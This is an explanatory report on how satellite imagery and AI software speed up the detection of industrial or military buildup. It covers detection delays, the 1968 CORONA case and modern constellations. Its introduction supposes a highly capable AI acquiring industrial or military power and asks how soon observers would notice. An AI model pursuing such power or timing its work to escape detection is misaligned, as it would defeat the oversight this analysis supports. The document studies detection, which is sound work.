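# AI-assisted intelligence analysis and the speed of detecting physical buildup

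## How a buildup is detected and where time is lost

A buildup is the physical growth of industrial or military capability at places that outsiders could in principle observe. Examples include a factory going up, a power line reaching a new site, missiles arriving at a base and troops gathering near a border. Intelligence services look for such growth largely with satellites and aircraft, then check what the images suggest against intercepted signals, human reporting and public information. This combination is called all-source analysis. Over the past decade they have added artificial intelligence (AI), mainly software that identifies objects in images or compares images of one place over time and flags meaningful differences (change detection). One reason is the volume of data. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery and location data, says on its page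 *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* that its data could triple within five to ten years.

Most of this work serves ordinary military warning, but the same methods bear on a newer question. If an AI far more capable than people, or a group using one, set out to acquire industrial or military power, how soon would others notice, and would their own AI help them notice sooner? The AI or group might plan in hours what would take a human staff months, but it would still have to build factories, connect power supplies or make weapons, and some of that work would be visible to satellites. The answer depends on how long the work takes once it becomes visible and how long observers need to work out what they are seeing.

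### Sensors and resolution

Optical satellites photograph reflected sunlight, so they need daylight and a gap in the clouds. Clouds typically cover about 67% of Earth's surface, according to an estimate in NASA's *Cloudy Earth*, and over land only 30% of skies are completely clear.

Radar avoids both problems because the satellite sends out its own pulses and records the echoes, at wavelengths that pass through cloud. For a given wavelength, however, finer detail needs a longer antenna. According to NASA's *What is Synthetic Aperture Radar?*, a radar in orbit working at a wavelength of about 5 centimetres would need an antenna some 4,250 metres long to resolve 10 metres on the ground. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) imitates a long antenna by combining a sequence of measurements from a short one as the satellite moves along its orbit. As Ager notes in *An Overview of SAR Imaging*, SAR's resolution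 does not depend on distance from the ground, which makes it well suited to satellites. Buildings and other man-made structures also return a characteristic strong echo, because the pulse bounces off both the ground and the wall. However, SAR images have a grainy pattern called speckle and need several rounds of correction before anyone can use them.

A photograph may establish that a power station exists, while a thermal sensor, which records heat, can show warm flues between its boiler hall and chimneys, which is evidence that the station is running. Radio receivers can detect the transmissions of a unit that has hidden itself from cameras. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Intelligence, Surveillance and Reconnaissance* (2023), a doctrine note, uses a tank to explain why analysts want several kinds of sensor at once. A camera can photograph the tank, an infrared sensor can detect its heat,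 and a receiver can pick up its radio transmissions. One type of radar detects it while it moves, and SAR can image it when it stops. A crew that uses netting or radio silence to defeat one sensor may still be detected by another.

Resolution describes how much detail an image holds. Satellite operators usually give it as the width of ground that one pixel covers. Vantor's *Clarity and confidence* puts most commercial imagery at 2 to 5 metres, with high-resolution sensors at 70, 50 and 30 centimetres. Pixel size is only a rough guide, since an object has to span several pixels before anyone can identify it. Image analysts therefore use a scale that rates images from 0 (useless) to 9 by the tasks they support. The Federation of American Scientists' *National Image Interpretability Rating Scales* reproduces the criteria, and the examples below come from its list for visible-light images. Ground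 resolved distance is, roughly, the smallest separation at which two objects can be told apart.

| Level | Ground resolved distance | What an analyst can make out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 9 m | a medium-sized port |
| 2 | 4.5–9 m | large buildings such as factories |
| 3 | 2.5–4.5 m | whether support vehicles are present at a mobile missile base |
| 4 | 1.2–2.5 m | an open missile silo door |
| 6 | 0.40–0.75 m | the spare tyre on a medium-sized truck |
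| 7 | 0.20–0.40 m | details of a silo door's hinges |

A large construction site is thus visible in coarse images well before its purpose is clear. The scale also depends heavily on prior knowledge. One of its level 2 radar criteria is detecting the roads, fences and hard standing of missile silos "within a known ICBM complex". The same pattern of roads and fences in an unfamiliar desert would support a much weaker conclusion. The British doctrine note distinguishes four degrees of certainty: detecting means establishing that something is there, recognising means establishing that it is a motor vehicle, classifying means establishing that it is a car, and identifying means naming the make and model.

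### From request to report

Armed forces and intelligence agencies divide the work of turning a question into an answer into tasking, collection, processing, exploitation and dissemination, or TCPED.

Tasking decides where sensors will point. Under UK Ministry of Defence procedure, collection managers check that a request is valid, realistic and not a duplicate, rank it against the commander's priorities, and match it to a sensor that can observe the target. They work down the ranked list until capacity runs out, which it always does. Requests they do not reach wait for the next planning cycle, if they still matter by then. Managers can sometimes include a low-ranking target because a sensor will pass over it on the way to a more important one.

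Collection is the gathering of raw data, for example by a satellite passing overhead. Processing turns that data into something usable, such as a corrected image laid on a map. In exploitation, an analyst identifies objects in the image (a tank, heading south), then adds context (friendly forces are a kilometre to the south, so the tank is advancing on them and is within range), and may go on to assess intent and predict what comes next. Dissemination gets the result to people who can use it, either by sending it to them or by posting it where they can find it.

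The steps need not run in that order. An aircraft crew can exploit images while still collecting them, and an analyst who finds an image puzzling often requests another. The process can take from seconds, for a threat warning, to months, for a study of patterns of activity at a site.

### The four delays

Detection time is the time from the first visible sign of a buildup to a judgement, by someone able to report it, of what the buildup is. It is the sum of four delays:

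detection time = waiting + delivery + noticing + judging

*Waiting* runs from the first visible sign until a sensor takes a usable image of the place. *Delivery* covers sending that image to the ground, processing it and getting it to the person or program that will examine it. *Noticing* lasts until a person or program picks out the sign as worth attention. *Judging* is deciding what it is for. The clock runs from when the sign becomes visible, whether or not anyone is looking, until the judgement is made, so an image that sits unread in an archive for three months adds three months to noticing. Passing the finished report up to a minister takes further time, which reduces the remaining warning.

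Cloud lengthens the wait for a usable optical image. Let *R* be the revisit time, the interval between successive chances to image the same place, and let *p* be the chance that any one pass has a clear view. If a sign of buildup appears at a random moment between passes, and the weather on each pass is independent of the weather on the others, the average wait is *R* × (1/*p* − ½). With one optical pass a day and a 30% chance of a clear view, the average wait is about 2.8 days. For a radar satellite on the same schedule, where *p* is close to 1, it is about half a day. Real cloud can persist from one pass to the next, which makes bad spells longer than the formula suggests, but a partly cloudy sky may still leave the site visible.

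Intelligence agencies seldom publish how their own time divides among the four delays. The nearest public measurements come from civilian emergency mapping, which follows much the same steps. The EU's Copernicus Emergency Management Service (2025) maps disaster areas from satellite images, on request and around the clock, and delivers the maps in 24 to 48 hours on average. Wania and colleagues (2021), in *Increasing Timeliness of Satellite-Based Flood Mapping Using Early Warning Systems*, found that tasking the satellites and acquiring the images take up to 76% of that workflow on average. They then tested having forecasters request images about 48 hours before a flood's expected start, when the forecast looked serious enough, without waiting for a civil protection agency to request a map. Across 14 European floods, this cut the average time to deliver the first map from 28 hours 47 minutes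 to 16 hours 5 minutes without requiring faster interpretation, mostly because satellites took the images earlier.

In *Improved Satellite-Based Emergency Mapping through Automated Triggering of Processes*, Mühlbauer, Friedemann and colleagues (2024) looked for delays in the same service. They found them before the request (which arrives on average 20 hours after the event), between the request and the tasking of a satellite, between the taking of the image and its delivery, and in the interpretation by eye. They observe that most efforts at improvement have focused on interpretation. Automatic image recognition is most obviously useful at that stage, but most of the time in emergency mapping is spent on the other stages.

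Someone on the ground knows that a flood is happening and roughly where, so noticing it takes almost no time, and judging it means drawing the water's edge. But when a buildup's owner wants to keep it secret, noticing and judging can take longer than all the other steps.

### Build time and warning time

Build time is the time from the first visible sign of a buildup to a usable capability. Warning time is what remains after detection:

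warning time = build time − detection time

If a plant takes eighteen months from first earthworks to first output, and observers take four months to work out what it is, they have fourteen months of warning. If the builder finishes in three months and detection still takes four, observers get no warning, because the plant has already been running for a month when they identify it. Even a positive warning time may be too short, because governments need time to agree on a response and carry it out.

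Nuclear inspection has worked with a comparison of this kind for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) estimates a conversion time for each form of nuclear material, meaning the time needed to turn it into the metal components of a bomb, and uses it to set how promptly inspectors must be able to detect a diversion. For plutonium or highly enriched uranium already in metal form the estimate is 7 to 10 days. For the same materials locked up in irradiated fuel it is one to three months, and for uranium enriched to less than 20% it is three to twelve. (The agency's glossary also contains the term "detection time", but there it means the time *available* for detection, which is closer to build time in the sense used above.)

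The assumptions behind those estimates are deliberately pessimistic. The agency assumes that the conversion plants already exist, that the builder has tested the processes on substitute materials, and that every non-nuclear part of the weapon is finished. Estimates of build time for any capable adversary should be similarly cautious. Design, procurement and rehearsal can all happen before there is anything to photograph, and build time doesn't include them. A builder who plans very well may therefore have a short build time even if construction proceeds at its usual pace.

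### What AI can shorten

AI can act directly on delivery, noticing and judging, which mostly involve moving and interpreting information. To speed delivery, a program on board the satellite can examine an image as soon as the sensor takes it and send down a short message about what it found, which needs far less bandwidth than the raw data. NGA's deputy director, Brett Markham, told a congressional subcommittee that the agency has also placed processing hubs on the ground near military users to shorten the time from collection to analysis. For noticing, Markham (2026) said that automated tools for change detection and pattern recognition do about 30% of the agency's basic analytic work. He added that military commands report that Maven, the agency's object-recognition programme, has cut the time to detect objects of interest by as much as 80% "in some cases".

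The 80% figure is a best case reported by the users themselves, and it covers only finding objects, which is one component of detection time as defined above. If noticing takes one day out of ten, an 80% cut saves less than a day. Judging is harder to measure. The British doctrine note predicted in 2023 that machines would in future link anomalies across many data streams and indicate what they might lead to.

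The wait for a satellite image depends mainly on the number of satellites, their orbits and sensors, and the weather. AI can help at the margin by pointing the existing satellites better, but scheduling cannot make a satellite pass over sooner or clear the clouds beneath it. NGA plans a service that continuously offers its collection managers options for where to look next, based on the state of the constellation, standing needs and events.

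How much AI helps overall therefore depends on which delay is longest. In the flood-mapping figures, acquiring the image takes 76% of the time, so software that made every other step instantaneous would cut the total by 24%. Where images arrive daily but nobody examines them for months, software could shorten nearly the whole delay.

### Known sites and unknown ones

NGA distinguishes monitoring known behaviours at known locations from searching for unknown behaviours at unknown locations. The two are different jobs, with different delays.

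A known site is photographed under standing orders, and analysts have earlier images for comparison and some idea what the site is for. A new building stands out against last month's image, so the largest remaining delay is often the wait for the next image. Broad area search, which means looking for a kind of object or activity over a large region without knowing where it is, has none of these advantages. The site may rank too low on every tasking list to be photographed. If a satellite does photograph it, the image is one among a great many that show nothing of interest, and whoever spots the site has to establish its history before judging its purpose.

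False alarms grow with the area as well. An excellent program might wrongly flag one empty scene in 10,000. If it checked 100 known sites, it would raise about one false alarm per hundred passes. If it searched a country of 10 million square kilometres, cut into one-kilometre squares, it would raise about 1,000 on every pass. If that country held ten real sites and the program found them all, its precision (the share of alarms that are real) would be about 1%, and analysts would have to look at about a hundred alarms for each site they confirmed. Judging those alarms would take up part of the time the program saved in noticing.

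One way to limit the problem is tipping and cueing, in which a detection by one sensor directs another, usually more detailed, sensor to the same place. A wide, coarse image narrows the search from the whole country to a list of candidate sites, which can then be checked with a sharper image. Each check may require another wait for a satellite, so a search can go through the same four delays more than once.

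The way intelligence work is organised also hampers detection. The UK Ministry of Defence concedes that the traditional way of combining intelligence suits "known unknowns", gaps that someone has already identified and asked about. Sensors collect far more than anyone requested, and users delete or ignore most of the surplus because it meets no formal requirement. The first image of an unexpected buildup could easily be in that surplus. Software can search it at a scale no analytic workforce could match, but only if someone has kept the images.

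## CORONA and the 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia

CORONA, the first successful series of American reconnaissance satellites, returned its first film in August 1960 and flew until 1972. Nobody could examine the photographs until the film came back to Earth, and waiting for it was often the longest delay once a satellite had photographed a site. In August 1968 a CORONA satellite photographed Soviet forces preparing to invade Czechoslovakia, but the film came down on 22 August, after the invasion had begun.

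### From camera to interpreter

CORONA covered large areas to find new construction and other targets. GAMBIT, a second type of film satellite in service from 1963, photographed selected targets in more detail. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Corona Comes in From the Cold*, the smallest objects interpreters could detect in CORONA's pictures measured 35 to 40 feet (11 to 12 metres) in the early years and 6 to 10 feet (2 to 3 metres) by 1972.

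The satellite in orbit during the Czechoslovak crisis flew as Mission 1104. The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs American spy satellites, documented the flight in its *CORONA J Performance Evaluation Report* (1969). The satellite left Vandenberg Air Force Base in California on 7 August with two panoramic cameras, one looking forward and one aft, and about 16,000 feet (4.9 kilometres) of film for each. The exposed film wound onto spools inside two recovery capsules. After seven days the first capsule separated and descended by parachute until an aircraft caught it in mid-air. The cameras then spent eight days filling the second. A C-119 transport plane had made the first mid-air catch of a returning capsule in 1960, according to the mapping society ASPRS.

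This arrangement added days of delay before the film left orbit. A photograph taken just after the first capsule left stayed in orbit for eight days, until the second left. If the cameras used film at an even rate, the average delay was four days.

NRO's *Bridgehead Photographic Processing Facility Fact Book* (1975) describes the next step, developing the film at an Eastman Kodak plant in Rochester, New York. By then the plant was handling film from GAMBIT and from HEXAGON, CORONA's successor, so the book is a better guide to CORONA's procedure than to its exact times. An Air Force plane and then a truck brought the capsule to the plant. Staff unwound the film in the dark, checked it for damage with infrared viewers and fed it through a developing machine at 23 to 27 feet a minute, which could take 24 hours. They then sorted the film by region of the world and printed copies in order of customer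 priority. One HEXAGON capsule required about 1.4 million feet (425 kilometres) of black-and-white copies for 23 customers. Staff could rush out particular frames to meet a critical need, but they handled the rest in the usual order.

In the early 1960s, Colonel William King, who ran an Air Force satellite programme called Samos, estimated that film-return photographs would be available three days after recovery, according to The Space Review's *Intersections in real time*. Exposed film spent an average of four days in orbit, so photographs would reach an interpreter about a week after exposure on average, and after eleven days for the earliest frames in the capsule.

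Full interpretation took longer. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *KH-4 Mission 1111 IPIR Number 19 OAK Supplement Part XIII* (1970) covers CORONA film exposed between 23 July and 10 August 1970. It is dated 1 September, 22 days after the last exposure and 40 days after the first. It was one part of a long numbered series, so interpreters had probably reported the urgent findings earlier.

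Delays of this length did little harm when the buildup was slow. Interpreters could count bombers, missiles and submarines from film a few weeks old because the totals would not have changed much, but an army can assemble in two weeks.

### August 1968

Alexander Dubček became leader of Czechoslovakia's Communist Party in January 1968 and began political reforms that alarmed Soviet leaders. CIA's *Strategic Warning and The Role of Intelligence*, a history published with declassified documents, describes the military response. Soviet troops gathered along the Czechoslovak border in late March. On 9 May CIA reported that Soviet troops in Poland were moving towards Czechoslovakia, counted 39 Soviet divisions available for an intervention, and judged that Moscow was "saber-rattling" to slow the reforms. Troops of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, entered the country at the end of May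 for an exercise, and some Soviet units stayed after it ended. The exercises that followed gave cover for assembling an invasion force.

The dates below come from CIA, except those of the launch and the two recoveries, which come from NRO.

| Date (1968) | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 July | The Soviet Union begins a supply exercise, recalling reservists, taking over civilian transport and mobilising forces from Latvia to Ukraine. |
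| 26 July | CIA reports that Poland is under great pressure to prepare for an invasion. Three East German divisions move into restricted areas south of Berlin. |
| 31 July | Soviet forces in Hungary move into assembly areas. Western intelligence detects Soviet air forces preparing for operations in Czechoslovakia. |
| 3 August | CIA analysts warn that Soviet commanders have completed preparations sufficient for intervening. The same day, Czechoslovak and Warsaw Pact leaders issue a statement of solidarity, and fear of an invasion eases in Washington. |
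| 7 August | The United States launches Mission 1104. |
| 14 August | An aircraft recovers the first capsule. |
| 18 August | Soviet leaders decide to invade. Soviet military radio goes silent across Central Europe. |
| 20 August | At 11 p.m. a Soviet special forces battalion lands at Prague airport. |
| 21 August | Twenty divisions, about 250,000 men, invade from the north, east and south. |
| 22 August | An aircraft recovers the second capsule. |

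Film recovered after the invasion showed airfields packed with aircraft, and Soviet vehicles painted with white crosses to distinguish them from identical Czechoslovak ones. The crosses suggested that Soviet commanders were preparing to operate among Czechoslovak forces they did not control. The engineers who evaluated the mission thought its camera system was the best CORONA had yet flown, but the satellite could not transmit its pictures. One picture taken on 15 August stayed in orbit for a week, though interpreters could have seen it five days before the invasion if the satellite had been able to transmit it.

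Other sources had already revealed the buildup. Allied military missions in East Germany observed troop movements, and listening stations in southern Germany and Berlin intercepted Soviet communications. SR-71 aircraft flew along the border between East and West Germany and could monitor activity up to 100 kilometres inside the East. The CIA concludes that satellite photography was not really necessary by then.

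On 3 August, US analysts estimated that the Soviet preparations had taken about two weeks. Detecting the mobilisation took nearly that long from its start, which left almost no warning time. The United States had another 17 days only because Soviet leaders had not yet decided to use the force they had assembled.

Photographs could not have revealed the decision to invade before anyone had made it. On 17 July the CIA's estimates office wrote that it knew of no way to predict what event would trigger an intervention. On 20 August the agency's director, Richard Helms, told President Lyndon Johnson that Soviet leaders had returned to Moscow for an emergency meeting and that this, together with the military alert, probably meant an invasion. Johnson, who was due to announce arms talks with the Soviet Union the next day, assumed the meeting was about those talks.

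*From Spring, into a Long Winter's Night*, a US National Security Agency history published in Cryptologic Almanac, quotes the writer Angelo Codevilla, who thought the intercepted conversations were relevant but so numerous that they confused even experienced analysts. Two White House officials were convinced that an invasion was imminent but felt they had too little information to predict the date. The Defense Intelligence Agency had no developed system for issuing formal warnings. One scholar cited in the history believed that the system the agency built later would almost certainly have produced a warning by 19 August.

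The published accounts conflict on two points. The Space Review's *The long road to near-real-time satellite reconnaissance* states that the invasion surprised American intelligence and that the invading units escaped detection by keeping their communications secure. CIA maintains that it gave ample strategic warning all summer but concedes that the invasion itself surprised much of the intelligence community. It treats the radio silence as the sign that revealed the decision to invade. The accounts are compatible if the surprise was mainly about timing.

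The accounts of the film are harder to reconcile. CIA mentions a single canister, recovered after the invasion, and says its analysts had no satellite photography for three weeks. NRO records two capsules, the first recovered six days before the invasion. According to The Space Review, the pictures in the first capsule were taken too early to show clear signs of the buildup. That is puzzling, because they were taken between 7 and 14 August, and CIA holds that the Warsaw Pact had mobilised by the end of July. Cloud or the choice of targets might explain why the pictures did not show the buildup clearly.

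Dino Brugioni, a former photographic intelligence official, offered another explanation. He told The Space Review that a later, closer look at the first capsule's film had revealed invasion stripes on Soviet tanks, which interpreters had missed. The magazine could not verify his account. If he was right, the film could have reached interpreters by about 17 August, on King's three-day estimate, and the warning failed because they missed the stripes, not because the film arrived late. Even then, the stripes would have shown that the army was ready to invade before its leaders had decided to. The National Security Agency's history does little to settle the matter, because censors have blacked out much of its account of what American listeners heard.

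### The KH-11 and electronic relay

The Air Force had tried to send satellite pictures by radio from the start. Its Samos satellites developed film on board, scanned it and transmitted the result. The first one to reach orbit, in January 1961, could resolve only about 30 metres on the ground, and the next model needed five to eight minutes to transmit a single frame. Returning film in a capsule was slow, but a capsule could carry far more pictures than a radio link of the time could send. King calculated that a film-return satellite could photograph 100 targets a day for three days, and that a transmitting satellite would need 40 days to send the same data.

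Few senior officials made speed a priority in the 1960s. In 1966 the committee that set requirements for reconnaissance satellites backed a quick-response system, but ten months later it decided that it had no urgent need for one. John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, warned that a possible future crisis would not justify the cost on its own. The invasion of Czechoslovakia strengthened the argument for getting pictures faster, but President Richard Nixon's administration did not approve a new satellite until September 1971.

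The NRO launched that satellite, the KH-11, on 19 December 1976. Its light-sensitive detectors turned images into electrical signals. According to The Space Review, the satellite sent those signals up to a relay satellite in a much higher orbit, using a frequency that could not penetrate the atmosphere so that the Soviet Union could not detect them from the ground. The relay satellite then sent them on another frequency to a ground station in the United States. The KH-11 became operational on 20 January 1977, the day of President Jimmy Carter's inauguration. The next day, the CIA's acting director showed Carter satellite photographs of the ceremony.

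Pictures could now reach Washington within minutes. Film stayed in use for a time because GAMBIT still had advantages in the short term, according to The Space Review's *GAMBIT vs KENNEN* (KENNEN was the KH-11's code name). The NRO launched the last GAMBIT in 1984, and the last HEXAGON exploded above its launch pad in 1986.

### The delay that remained

Even with electronic relay, analysts still had to wait for a satellite to pass overhead in daylight and clear weather. The NRO did not launch a second KH-11 until June 1978, and large commercial constellations were decades away. But once a satellite had taken a picture, almost all the remaining delay came from interpretation.

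According to The Space Review, by the early to mid-1960s CORONA was flying almost monthly and returning so much film that the intelligence community struggled to process it all. The film arrived in batches with gaps between them, whereas a satellite that transmitted its images would add more every day. In early 1968 the committee that chose targets for American imaging satellites outlined a warning system of two satellites that would photograph 70,000 to 140,000 targets a year, or roughly 190 to 380 a day, and send the pictures down within an hour.

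A small shortfall in the number of images interpreters can read can undo the gain from faster delivery. Suppose that 400 images arrive each day and interpreters can read 300. After a month, 3,000 images are waiting, which is ten days' work. If interpreters read them in order, a new image that reached the ground in minutes will wait ten days, longer than the week that CORONA film took to arrive on average. In practice, interpreters look at urgent targets first, so images of places nobody has asked about wait the longest.

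Officials anticipated some of this. In the first half of 1969 Roland Inlow, who chaired the targeting committee, studied how near-real-time pictures would affect the National Photographic Interpretation Center and the people who used its reports. In 1972 CIA set up a group to prepare the agency for the new satellite, the KH-11. It is unclear how far interpreters fell behind after the KH-11 began flying in 1976, because most of the pages on it that NRO declassified in 2021 date from 1969 to 1971. Relay cut delivery from days or weeks to minutes, but a person still had to read each picture and the number of pictures kept growing, so the delay shifted from delivery to interpretation. Forty years later the Pentagon started Project Maven to have software do part of that reading.

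## Small-satellite constellations and automatic cueing

The first KH-11 was the only satellite of its kind in orbit until 1978. By late 2026, several companies and the US government were operating constellations, groups of satellites that share the work of covering the same ground. In clear weather, these have cut the wait for an image of a known site from days to hours. When one satellite detects something, another can also be directed to take a closer look, with software handling part of the coordination. Finding a site that nobody has listed still depends on images that are either low-resolution or infrequent.

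### How often satellites can image a place

Planet, an American company, covers the most ground. *EarthSight* (Erol, Lee and Mahajan, 2025) reports that Planet's satellites deliver near-daily images and cover 200 million square kilometres a day, more than Earth's land area of about 149 million. The pixels are roughly 3 metres wide, which is enough to show a new building but seldom its purpose.

Other companies fly satellites that take sharper images of whatever customers order. The table shows the revisit rates they advertise. The figures for ICEYE come from Defence Industry Europe's *ICEYE launches Gen4 satellite with 16 cm SAR imagery*, those for Umbra from the satellite directory eoPortal, and those for Vantor, BlackSky and Capella Space from the companies' own pages.

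| Operator | Sensor | Advertised revisit | Finest resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planet | optical | about once a day | roughly 3 m |
| BlackSky | optical | hourly | 35 cm |
| Vantor | optical | up to 15 times a day | 30 cm |
| ICEYE | radar | under 15 minutes | 16 cm |
| Capella Space | radar | every 3 to 6 hours | 25 cm |
| Umbra | radar | under an hour | 25 cm |

A revisit is only an opportunity to take an image. The operator may use it for another customer's order, or cloud may block the view. The revisit rate also depends on where the site is. Vantor's 15 revisits a day apply "in some locations", according to European Space Imaging's *Vantor WorldView Legion Satellites* (2024). Two of Vantor's six newest satellites cross every latitude at about 10:30 in the morning, local time. The other four orbit only between 45 degrees north and south and pass at varying times of day. A site in Iran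 therefore gets many more chances than one near Moscow. BlackSky's hourly rate holds only in daylight. *Smartflow* (McVicar, Avant and colleagues, 2025) describes it as up to 15 times a day from dawn until dusk.

Published revisit figures for radar satellites disagree. The European Space Agency (ESA) lists a mean revisit of 20 hours at the equator for ICEYE, 80 times the interval the company advertises. ESA's figure probably dates from a much smaller fleet, although the same page counts 82 ICEYE satellites launched as of 2026. Outside customers can use fewer than that, because the count includes satellites launched for ICEYE's clients, as ICEYE (2025) made clear when the total was 62. For Umbra, the reseller UP42 offers four revisits a day, or one every six hours (*Umbra*), while eoPortal lists a revisit time of under an hour.

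Operators rarely publish what they collected, but European Space Imaging, which sells Vantor's images in Europe, gives one example. After the February 2023 earthquake in Turkey, it received an order for images of 21 areas, which took three days to collect. It calculates that the newer satellites would have covered all 21 within 24 hours of the earthquake. Because the 24-hour figure doesn't come from real operations, the improvement in practice may be smaller.

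The US government publishes no revisit rate for its own fleet. Chris Scolese, director of the NRO, told Defense One (2024) that adversaries could no longer hide "because you're constantly being looked at", but two years later his deputy, Adkins (2026), described the agency's capabilities in *Vigilance Without Delay* as considerable "yet still finite". By then NRO had launched more than 200 satellites in a few years, and its proliferated fleet (many small satellites in low orbits) had made more than 400,000 collections in 2025. That total is three to six times the number of targets a year that the American targeting committee wanted to photograph in 1968. It averages about 1,100 collections a day worldwide, which is too few to observe more than a small number of places constantly.

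### How radar forms an image

According to ESA's specifications, each ICEYE satellite carries a synthetic aperture radar antenna 3.2 metres long. The antenna sends 2,000 to 10,000 pulses a second towards the ground on one side of the satellite's path, at a wavelength of about 3.1 centimetres.

The radar separates objects across the satellite's path by timing their echoes, because echoes from nearer objects return sooner. The smallest separation it can distinguish is *c*/(2*B*), where *c* is the speed of light and *B* is the bandwidth, the range of frequencies each pulse covers. A bandwidth of 299 megahertz gives 0.5 metres along the slanting line from satellite to ground. The distance is larger when measured on the ground because the beam arrives at an angle, and it doubles to 1 metre at 30 degrees from the vertical.

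Along the path, the radar relies on its own motion. The beam has spread to about 6 kilometres by the time it reaches the ground, so a single pulse could not distinguish two factories in the same valley. But the frequency of an object's echo rises slightly as the satellite approaches and falls as it moves away, and objects at different points along the path go through this change at different moments. A computer combines the echoes to work out where each object lies. The resolution is roughly

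λ*R* / 2*A*

where λ is the wavelength, *R* the distance to the object, and *A* the distance the satellite travels while the object stays in the beam. If the beam points in a fixed direction, *A* is the width of the beam, which grows in proportion to *R*. Distance then cancels out, and the best possible resolution is half the antenna's length, or 1.6 metres. To do better, the satellite turns its beam to stay on one spot. ICEYE's longest stare lasts 25 seconds, during which the satellite travels about 190 kilometres, and the formula then gives 5 centimetres, the value ESA lists.

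Satellites cover less area when they image in finer detail. ICEYE's widest mode covers a scene 100 kilometres square at a resolution of just under 15 metres, while its standard close-up mode covers 5 kilometres square at 1 metre. One wide scene covers the same area as 400 close-ups. According to eoPortal, Capella's satellites can likewise cover a 5-kilometre square at 25 centimetres, or a strip up to 100 kilometres long and 10 wide at 1.2 metres.

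An advertised resolution can also apply only to the sharper of an image's two directions. ICEYE's 25-second stare resolves 5 centimetres along the satellite's path but 50 centimetres across it. The processing then averages 20 versions of the scene to reduce speckle, and the finished ground image has a resolution of 1 metre. ICEYE's next satellite should reach 11 centimetres, according to *Iceye’s Fifth Generation SAR Satellite Built for 11cm Resolution* (Jewett, 2026).

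Radar cannot show colour, paint or writing at any resolution, so the white crosses on Soviet vehicles in 1968 would have been almost invisible to it. The top of a tall building is closer to the satellite than its base, so its echo arrives first and the building appears to lean towards the satellite, sometimes across its neighbours. Hills and large structures cast shadows that return no echo. Smooth tarmac and calm water reflect the pulse away and look black. Movement distorts the calculated position, so a lorry driving at 36 kilometres an hour can appear several hundred metres from its road. A metal roof hides whatever is beneath it. Radar is therefore much better suited to establishing that a large structure has appeared than what it is for.

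### Waiting for a clear sky

For optical satellites, let *r* be the revisit interval and *c* now the chance that cloud hides the place on any one pass. If the weather on each pass is independent of the others, a constellation needs 1/(1 − *c*) passes on average to get one clear image, and the mean interval between clear images is

*r* / (1 − *c*)

With daily passes and a 70% chance of cloud, a constellation gets a clear image of a site about every 3.3 days. A new sign of buildup appears in a clear image after 2.8 days on average. This is more than half the average gap between clear images because a random moment is more likely to fall within a long gap than a short one.

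Real cloud persists because weather systems take days to pass. Suppose cloud still covers the site on 70% of days, but a cloudy day has an 85% chance of being followed by another. The mean interval between clear images is still 3.3 days, because three days in ten are clear. But the clear days come in runs, and the cloudy spells between them last 6.7 days on average, twice as long as if each day's cloud were independent of the last. If a sign of buildup appears at a random moment, the average wait for the next clear image rises from 2.8 days to 5.2.

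Persistent cloud also weakens the case for many passes in one day. If cloud cover were independent on each of 15 daily passes, the chance of cloud on all of them would be about 0.5%. But the passes share the same weather, and a front that stays for two days can block all 30. Passing at different hours helps with fog that lifts by midday, an advantage that Vantor's chief executive emphasises. Cloud also limits automatic detection. BlackSky's construction detector, which McVicar and colleagues describe, filters out very cloudy images before it looks for building work.

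Clouds do not block radar, so a radar satellite that passes over a cloudy region once a day can provide more usable images than an optical constellation that passes every few hours.

### From a tip to a detailed image

A tipping-and-cueing chain can start with one satellite detecting a radio signal and end with another taking a close-up image. Suppose an army sets up a jammer to block satellite navigation around a new base in a remote area.

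The first step is to detect the jamming. Boumeftah, Klimas and Karabulut Kurt (2026), in *Space-Based GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Detection Evaluation Through Multi-Satellite Data Integration*, used data from CYGNSS, a set of small NASA satellites that measure ocean winds from GPS signals reflected off the sea. Part of each CYGNSS measurement covers a moment before any reflection could arrive, so it should contain only faint background noise. Strong noise there points to a transmitter on the ground. They measured how long it took for a satellite to come within range of each of 400 suspected sources of interference. With seven satellites, the median was 48 minutes, not counting the time needed to send down the data and analyse it. Their stricter test for lasting interference also requires high readings in two successive 90-minute periods, which would add up to three hours.

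The radio detection gives only a rough position, because each measurement reflects conditions over an area about 25 kilometres across. The second step is therefore a wide radar scene, 100 kilometres by 100 kilometres, of the kind ICEYE takes. Most commercial radar imagery is delivered 3 to 8 hours after it is ordered, according to Capella Space's *Solving SAR’s Largest Bottleneck* (2026).

Software then compares the scene with an earlier one and lists places that have changed. This takes little time next to the hours spent waiting for the image.

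The last step is a close-up of the most promising place, which an optical satellite can take in daylight if the sky is clear. European Space Imaging accepts orders until 30 minutes before the satellite takes the image and delivers it within 15 minutes after, so the close-up could arrive within 45 minutes of the order if a satellite is already approaching. At night or under cloud, the customer needs a second radar image, which takes another 3 to 8 hours.

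Together, these steps take about 5 to 17 hours. This total is an estimate of what a chain could achieve, not a measurement, because the times come from separate systems and some were reported by companies about their own products. It is less than the months needed to build a factory, but longer than a convoy takes to move.

A quiet construction site would give no such radio signal. The tip would have to come from Planet's daily images or a similar source, and cloud could delay that first step by several days. Cutting the remaining steps from 17 hours to 5 would then shorten the total time very little.

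Automation matters most in the hand-over from one step to the next, when a person or program has to choose which satellite will take the follow-up and which existing order it will displace. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the NRO's new constellation had outgrown traditional, labour-intensive ground control, and that Scolese wanted AI to manage it. By April 2026 Adkins was describing satellites that use AI for "adaptive tasking" and for coordination within the constellation, though he gave no figure for the time this saves.

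### What extra satellites add

Boumeftah and colleagues also measured how performance changed with the number of satellites. The second column below shows the share of the 400 suspected sources that came within range of a satellite in the first hour. The remaining columns show the gaps between close passes over the 50 strongest sources during 19 days.

| Satellites | In range within 1 hour | Median gap | Mean gap | Longest tenth of gaps exceed |
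|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 23 h 9 min | 27 h 37 min | 61 h 16 min |
| 3 | 49% | 8 h 14 min | 10 h 23 min | 23 h 10 min |
| 5 | 48% | 2 h 45 min | 6 h 39 min | 15 h 39 min |
| 7 | 53% | 1 h 49 min | 5 h 19 min | 14 h 6 min |

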